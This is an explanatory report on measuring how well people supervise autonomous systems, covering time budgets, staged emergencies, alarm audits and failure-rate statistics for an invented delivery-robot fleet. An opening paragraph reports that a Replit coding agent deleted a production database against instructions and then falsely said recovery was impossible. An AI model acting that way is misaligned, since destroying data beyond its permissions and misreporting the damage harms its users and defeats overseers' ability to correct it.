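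Most actions may be reversible in this sense. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, Anthropic found that only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A company that required approval only for these would have 8 prompts per 1,000 actions instead of 1,000. However, a Claude model classified each action separately, and a series of reversible steps can be hard to undo once other people have built on the result.

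The company also has to know that it can restore the earlier state. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a production database despite repeated instructions restricting changes. According to Yan and colleagues, it then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. A supervisor who believed that report would have given up while the damage could still be repaired, so a company should test its own backups rather than rely on the agent's account.

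## Measuring the parameters on a particular system

A company that puts people in charge of delivery robots has to choose a span and a latency before it has any measurements of its own. It can start with borrowed figures if it then tests them on its own robots, screens and staff. An invented company, for example, has 20 operators, and its robots travel along the pavement at 1.5 metres per second. Each robot raises about two alarms an hour, and each alarm takes two minutes to handle. Fifteen robots would fill an operator's hour, and the 70 per cent ceiling on utilisation reduces that to ten. The company therefore starts with ten robots per operator. It borrows its latency from the UN regulation for cars and expects operators to answer urgent alarms within ten seconds. Until the company finishes its tests, attendants walk near the robots and can stop them by hand.

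### Deriving a time budget for each hazard

The company lists the ways a robot can cause harm and works out a time budget for each from how the robot and its surroundings move. If a robot travels at speed v towards a danger at distance d and brakes at a rate a, its braking distance is v²/2a. Braking must therefore start within

B = d/v − v/(2a).

Suppose a robot fails to recognise the edge of a road, and an operator could first see the mistake on camera when the robot is 6 metres away. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot would reach the edge in 4 seconds. Braking at 1.5 m/s² takes 0.75 metres, which the robot would otherwise cover in 0.5 seconds, so the budget is 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 seconds. The company counts an intervention as taking effect when the robot starts to brake, so the latency includes the delay on the radio link, while the budget already allows for the braking distance.

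Other budgets depend on the surroundings. The robots start to cross a road only when the pedestrian light has just turned green. On the company's routes, a robot that stalls halfway has at least 25 seconds before the traffic moves, and it needs 5 of those seconds to clear the road. A robot that blocks the pavement becomes a nuisance gradually, so the company agrees a limit with the city.

| Hazard | Does the robot raise an alarm? | Time budget |
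|---|---|---|
| Driving into a road it has not recognised | No | 3.5 s |
| Stalling on a crossing | Yes | 20 s |
| Blocking the pavement | Yes | 10 min |

The borrowed ten-second figure is far too long for the first hazard and shorter than necessary for the other two. The blocked pavement does not limit the span either, because with ten robots and random alarms, just under 4 per cent of requests would take longer than ten minutes from alarm to solution, and the company accepts up to 5 per cent. It applies the same limit to stalls on crossings.

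### Recording every stage

For each stall, the company records when each stage of the intervention happens. One stall might produce this record:

| Moment | Recorded by | Time since the stall |
|---|---|---|
| Robot stalls | Wheel sensors | 0 s |
| Alarm sounds at the desk | Alarm log | 3.0 s |
| Operator opens the robot's camera view | Desk software | 7.5 s |
| Operator sends a first command | Desk software | 11.8 s |
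| Operator sends the correct command | Desk software | 14.6 s |
| Robot moves | Wheel sensors | 15.1 s |

The intervention latency is 15.1 seconds. A company that timed only from the alarm to the first command would record 8.8 seconds and conclude that the operator had met the ten-second target. The robot's clock and the desk's clock have to be synchronized, because a two-second error would matter here. No sensor records when the operator understands the problem, so the interval between opening the camera view and sending the correct command covers both understanding and deciding.

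When people respond to alarms on foot, researchers need cameras to time them. For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues put up to six cameras in each patient's room at a children's hospital and matched the video to the monitors' timestamps. They measured the time from each alarm until a nurse entered the room or looked in through a window or door. When no clinician was in the room, the median response time to potentially critical alarms was 3.3 minutes in intensive care and 9.8 minutes on an ordinary ward. These times don't include whatever the nurse did next. They also may not be typical of an average shift, because the researchers recorded only on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m. and first approached nurses whose patients had the most alarms.

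People may also work differently when they know someone is recording them. Four of the 36 nurses told Bonafide and colleagues that they had responded faster because of the filming, and others may have done so without realising it. The delivery company can reduce this effect by recording every shift for months, so that operators get used to it, and can detect it by checking whether response times lengthen after the first few weeks.

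### Staging emergencies during normal work

Suppose a robot stalls on a crossing once in 2,000 hours of driving. An operator with ten robots sees a stall about once in 25 shifts, and all 20 operators together see four a week. Collecting 300 real stalls would take 75 weeks, so the company adds staged stalls as seeded events. On average, half the operators get one staged stall a week and the other half get one every two weeks, which makes 15 a week and 300 in 20 weeks.

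The company can compare the two rates to check whether the test itself makes operators more alert. People miss more targets when targets are rare, and even at the slower rate, stalls are several times more common than in normal operation. If the operators who see fewer staged stalls respond later, the company should expect even later responses at the natural rate.

Operators must not be able to predict the events. *Inhospital cardiac arrest* used unannounced simulations on hospital wards, covering day and night shifts, weekdays and weekends. A nurse manager chose the room, and nobody else on the staff knew the time, place or scenario. The delivery company has a computer draw the times at random from the whole roster, including the last half hour of a shift.

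A staged stall must not endanger anyone. The company feeds recorded video and sensor data of a stalled robot to the desk, so a wrong command cannot move a real machine. A second operator quietly watches the tested operator's real robots and steps in if one needs urgent help, which also ends the test. Staff know that the tests take place and that managers will not use the results to discipline individuals. Some events need to be staged while operators are busy, even though this seems less safe, because the measurements would otherwise leave out the delays that arise at those times.

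A debriefing after each event can reveal faults unrelated to the operator's speed. Stærk, Lauridsen and colleagues used unannounced simulations to look for errors in the hospital's systems (*In-situ simulations to detect patient safety threats during in-hospital cardiac arrest*, 2023). At the delivery desk, a staged stall might show that a pop-up message covers the "stop" button.

### Fake threats in baggage screening

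Airports stage events on a much larger scale. Threat image projection inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs into the images of passengers' bags, records whether screeners report them and gives them feedback. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport detected 88 per cent of these inserted images. At many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum detection rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

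The 88 per cent probably overstates how well screeners detect real threats. Fifty-one screeners rated a sample of 600 projected images and considered 34 per cent unrealistic, for example because a bomb seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or because a gun lay in plain view on a small purse. The share was 65 per cent for images projected onto loose items in a tray and 8 per cent for images projected into bags. If screeners caught every unrealistic image, an overall rate of 88 per cent means they caught about 82 per cent of the others.

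Even the 82 per cent detection rate applies to threats that the system deliberately shows often, partly to keep screeners alert. Real threats are much rarer and therefore easier to miss. The rate is better suited to comparing screeners, and Riz à Porta and colleagues note that those who do well on projected images also do well in a certification test.

The delivery company can check its staged stalls by showing operators recordings of real and staged stalls and asking which are staged. If the operators guess right more often than chance, they may be responding to a telltale sign, such as a short pause before the recorded video starts.

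### Measuring neglect time with a second task

Staged events test the operator and the robot together. To measure how long the robot can manage alone, researchers give the operator another task. In *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005), 40 volunteers steered a simulated robot through a maze for as long as they liked. When a volunteer clicked a button to leave the robot, the software kept the volunteer from returning to it for a random time between 5 and 60 seconds, during which the volunteer steered a second robot or solved two-digit sums.

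The researchers measured performance as the robot's progress towards its goal, divided by the progress it could have made at top speed. After 30 seconds alone, robots that followed a list of waypoints still worked at about 40 per cent of capacity. Robots that needed joystick steering or an instruction at each junction made little or no progress. The interaction time was the time volunteers took to bring a robot back to its best performance.

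Forced absence solves Olsen and Wood's problem of operators returning to their robots early. It also requires only one or two robots, so a company can use it before buying a fleet. However, the software tells the operator when to return, so the method does not test whether an operator would notice that a robot needs help. The result also depends on the minimum performance the researcher sets. In *Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) describe this threshold as difficult to choose.

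Crandall and colleagues tested how well the method predicts team performance. They measured 13 people with the secondary-task method, predicted how long one operator with three robots would need to collect nine goals, and compared the predictions with the results of 24 others. The predictions were close in simple mazes, and they ranked the robot combinations almost correctly in all of them. In complex mazes with the less autonomous robots, people finished much sooner than predicted. They had parked the robots in different areas and waited for a goal to appear near one of them, a strategy that measurements on independent robots could not have shown.

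In a check with a real robot in a condemned building, following waypoints also lost some of the advantage it had over other control methods in simulation, because the robot could not locate itself precisely. The researchers advise measuring people with the same skills as the eventual operators. The delivery company should therefore measure its own staff on real pavements.

In the example, the company leaves robots alone on a closed route for 10, 20, 40 and 60 minutes. Their average progress stays above the company's minimum for 50 minutes, although they raise an alarm every 30 minutes. This suggests many of the alarms are unnecessary.

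### Awareness probes and workload scales

An operator can answer alarms promptly and still know little about the other robots. Crandall and Cummings mention SAGAT, which measures situation awareness by freezing a simulation at an unexpected moment, blanking the screens and asking the operator questions such as "Which robots are on a crossing?" The score is the share of answers that match the simulation.

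Such probes can reveal a gap in awareness before it causes a late response. But they work only in simulation, because nobody can freeze real traffic, and operators who are questioned repeatedly learn what to memorise. The probes also test memory, and an operator who cannot recall where a robot is may still be able to find it on the map within a second.

People use workload scales to rate how demanding their work was. The scales are easy to administer and can show when a load is too high to sustain for a whole shift. They can't reveal missed events, because an operator who never noticed a stalled robot has no reason to rate the shift as harder. Researchers also measure workload with secondary tasks or bodily signals. The company can use all these measures to investigate why responses are late, but it should base the span on the late responses.

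### Raising the number of robots in steps

To find out how many robots an operator can supervise, the company sets up a practice desk that plays back recorded traffic and alarms. Each of the 20 operators works there for four hours with 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 robots, in random order so that practice doesn't favour the larger loads. Each session includes five staged stalls on crossings, which makes 100 stalls per load. Operators may interrupt routine work to answer one. The results, again invented, are:

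| Robots | Median latency | 95th percentile | Late or unanswered, of 100 | 95% upper bound on the late share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 s | 15 s | 1 | 4.7% |
| 6 | 9 s | 17 s | 1 | 4.7% |
| 8 | 10 s | 23 s | 6 | 11.5% |
| 10 | 12 s | 41 s | 13 | 20% |
| 12 | 15 s | None | 24 | 32% |

With ten robots, the provisional span, more than half the responses took longer than the borrowed figure of ten seconds. The average operator answered well within the 20-second budget, but operators responded too late to 13 per cent of stalls. The share of late responses starts to rise between six and eight robots. With eight, the true share could be below 5 per cent, but the test does not show that it is, so the company reduces the span to six.

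In four of the 13 late responses with ten robots, the operator was busy with another robot. In the other nine, the operator was free but had not noticed the alarm. Crandall and Cummings warn that these two kinds of waiting are hard to tell apart, so the log has to show what the operator had open at the time. Better tools for routine problems would help only in the four cases where the operator was busy, while a more distinctive alarm might help in the other nine.

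### Late, missed and interrupted responses

With 12 robots, operators did not answer 7 of the 100 stalls within the 60 seconds that each test lasted. Because this is more than 5 per cent of stalls, the 95th percentile response time is above 60 seconds, but the test cannot give an exact figure. An analyst who dropped the seven unanswered stalls might wrongly report 48 seconds, which is the 95th percentile for the other 93.

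Statisticians call such a time "censored", meaning that it is known only to exceed a certain value. Hospital studies contain similar cases. In the simulation described in *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, each alarm stopped by itself after 75 seconds, so an unanswered alarm has a response time of more than 75 seconds. Bonafide and colleagues left out 108 alarms because the recording ended before a nurse came. *Using a Medical Intranet of Things System to Prevent Bed Falls* excluded alarms that nurses turned off after more than five minutes, because staff had often helped the patient before switching off the alarm. That reason was sensible in that study, but the same cut-off elsewhere could remove the slowest responses.

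The Kaplan–Meier method uses censored times without guessing how long they would have been. Take ten staged stalls. Operators respond after 5, 6, 8, 9, 12, 16 and 24 seconds. A real emergency cuts one test short after 13 seconds, and two stalls remain unanswered after 60. At each response, the analyst multiplies the share still waiting by

(r − 1)/r,

where r is the number of stalls still running just before the response. After the first five responses, the share still waiting is 50 per cent. The interrupted test then drops out, which leaves four stalls running. The response at 16 seconds reduces the share to 50 × 3/4 = 37.5 per cent, which is the estimated share of responses later than 20 seconds.

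Dropping the three incomplete tests would give one late response in seven, or 14 per cent. Dividing the three responses known to be late by all ten stalls would give 30 per cent, but this counts the interrupted test as a success. *Survival analysis for AdVerse events with VarYing follow-up times (SAVVY)* criticises the same shortcut in drug safety, where analysts often divide the number of patients with an observed side effect by the total number of patients.

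The method assumes that interruptions are unrelated to how slow the response would have been. If the second operator tends to end a test when the tested operator looks overwhelmed, the estimate will be too favourable.

### What 300 tests without a failure can show

Suppose operators handled 300 staged stalls without a single late response. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If each test fails with probability p and the tests are independent, the probability of no failures in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this falls to 5 per cent:

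p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

With n = 300, the company can claim only that fewer than about 1 per cent of responses are late. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the formula for samples above 30 and intend it for surgeons who report no complications. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000, a company would need 3,000 tests without a late response, which would take almost four years at 15 a week.

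The count also has to be complete. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see a report of no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. In ordinary work, a robot might stall and recover without anyone recording it. Seeded events help because the company knows when each one happened.

The company should test the whole chain together, from stall to movement. If 300 such tests produced no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 1 per cent. If the company tested the alarm and the operators separately, 300 times each without a failure, adding the two bounds would give 2 per cent. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such bounds makes the estimate even more pessimistic.

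### Differences between people and shifts

Tests on the same operator are not fully independent, because a slow operator is likely to be slow again. If each operator has m tests and the correlation between two tests on the same person is c, then n tests are worth roughly

n / [1 + (m − 1)c]

independent ones. With 15 tests each and a correlation of 0.1, 300 tests are worth 125, and the bound for a clean record rises from 1 to 2.4 per cent. In the extreme case, where each person always succeeds or always fails, the company has effectively tested only 20 people, and the bound is 14 per cent. It gains more by testing additional operators than by testing the same ones more often.

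An analyst can compare conditions within the same person. Bonafide and colleagues examined whether nurses responded more slowly after many alarms that had needed no action. They stratified the test by nurse, so that a slow nurse whose patients happened to have many such alarms would not create the effect. Response times rose with the number of these alarms in the previous two hours, but the sample was too small to adjust for how busy the nurses were, which could also explain the result.

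The delivery company's final test of the six-robot span uses 300 staged stalls during live work. Six responses are late, or 2 per cent, with an upper bound of about 3.9 per cent if the tests are independent. The 95th percentile response time is 18 seconds. The six late responses come from six different operators, but four of them occurred in the 75 night tests. If lateness were unrelated to time of day, four or more of the six would fall at night only about 4 per cent of the time. The night rate is 5.3 per cent, with an upper bound of about 12 per cent, so the company reduces the night span to four robots and stages more night tests.

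### When no span is safe

The stall tests do not cover a robot that drives into a road it has not recognised. The robot raises no alarm, and the operator has 3.5 seconds to stop it. When the company tests this at the practice desk with one robot per operator, operators stop the robot too late in 11 of 40 cases. Even a span of one is unsafe, so the company has to change the robot or the work it does.

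It could slow the robots to 0.5 metres per second near roads, which would raise the budget from 3.5 to 11.8 seconds. But an operator would still have to watch the right robot each time it approached a road, and with six robots, two would often need watching at once.

With an automatic stop, the operator no longer has to notice the mistake. The robot halts 2 metres before every road on its map and requests permission to cross. If nobody answers, it stays where it is. With four crossings an hour per robot and 15 seconds per answer, six robots add 6 minutes of work an hour and raise the operator's utilisation from 40 to 50 per cent. The company has to check that the map is complete. It also has to stage requests with a car approaching, to test whether operators wrongly approve the crossing.

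Third, the company could narrow the robots' task, for example to deliveries on a university campus with no public roads. This is the simplest change to test, but the company would lose every customer on the other side of a road. The company chooses the automatic stop instead and accepts slower deliveries.

### Auditing the alarms

The closed-route test suggested that many alarms were unnecessary, so the company audits a random sample of them. For each alarm, a reviewer records what caused it, whether it was correct, whether it needed action and what the operator did.

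Bonafide and colleagues call an alarm valid if it correctly identifies the patient's condition, and actionable if it also leads to treatment or a consultation, or should have done. An alarm that staff wrongly ignored therefore still counts as actionable. In intensive care, 95 per cent of heart-rate alarms were valid but only 1 per cent were actionable.

Reviewers also make mistakes, which matter most when useful alarms are rare. Research assistants in the study correctly recognised 96.9 per cent of the alarms that needed no action. On the ward, only 1 per cent of alarms for clinical conditions were actionable, but with the same error rate the assistants would have labelled about 4 per cent as actionable. A physician therefore checked every alarm after the training sessions. The delivery company has two people review each alarm and discuss any disagreement.

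The company reviews a random sample of 380 alarms. Only about one alarm in 4,000 comes from a stall on a crossing, so it adds the 20 most recent of those separately:

| Cause | Alarms | Needed action | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked path | 140 | 112 | 80% |
| Passer-by in the way | 160 | 4 | 2.5% |
| Weak radio signal | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| Whole random sample | 380 | 120 | 32% |
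| Stall on a crossing (added separately) | 20 | 18 | 90% |

Most passers-by move on within seconds, so delaying that alarm by 20 seconds would remove 140 of the 160 alarms. A replay of the recordings confirms that the four useful ones would still sound. The overall rate would fall from 2 to 1.3 alarms per robot per hour. The company doesn't delay the alarm for stalls, because a 20-second delay would use up the whole budget.

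The audit should cover the busiest hours as well as the average. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports a median of 9 audible alarms per baby per hour in the newborn unit in Kenya, and a highest hourly count of 201 alarms of all kinds. The sample also needs to include every shift, which is why the observers in *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* chose a shift at random each day.

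### Measuring again after a change

The automatic stop and the delayed alarm have changed the operators' work, so the company repeats the tests at six robots and tries eight again. With eight, operators are late for 4 stalls in 100, down from 6. The improvement could easily be due to chance, and the upper bound on the late rate is still 8.9 per cent, so the company keeps the span at six.

| Setting | Borrowed | After measurement |
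|---|---|---|
| Robots per operator, day | 10 | 6 |
| Robots per operator, night | 10 | 4, until more tests |
| Latency for a stall on a crossing | 10 s | 18 s (95th percentile), within a budget of 20 s |
| Unrecognised road | 10 s | Automatic stop, then approval |

The new latency is longer than the borrowed one but safer to plan with, because it covers the slow responses and the company has compared it with a time budget. It leaves a margin of only 2 seconds, which a small change to the camera view or alarm sound could use up.

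Any change to software, staffing, screens or routes should trigger new tests. Duke University's hospital study planned 20 simulated arrests in each of six units, then 20 more in one unit after that unit switched from remote monitoring to monitoring by local nurses. Twenty tests can reveal a large change in typical response times, but even if none of them fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent.

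To show again that no more than 5 per cent of responses are late, the delivery company needs at least 59 tests without a failure, which takes four weeks at 15 a week. If the manufacturer updates the robots every two weeks, each new update arrives before the live tests of the previous one are finished. The company can ask for fewer, larger updates, or run the 59 tests at the practice desk before installing each update.
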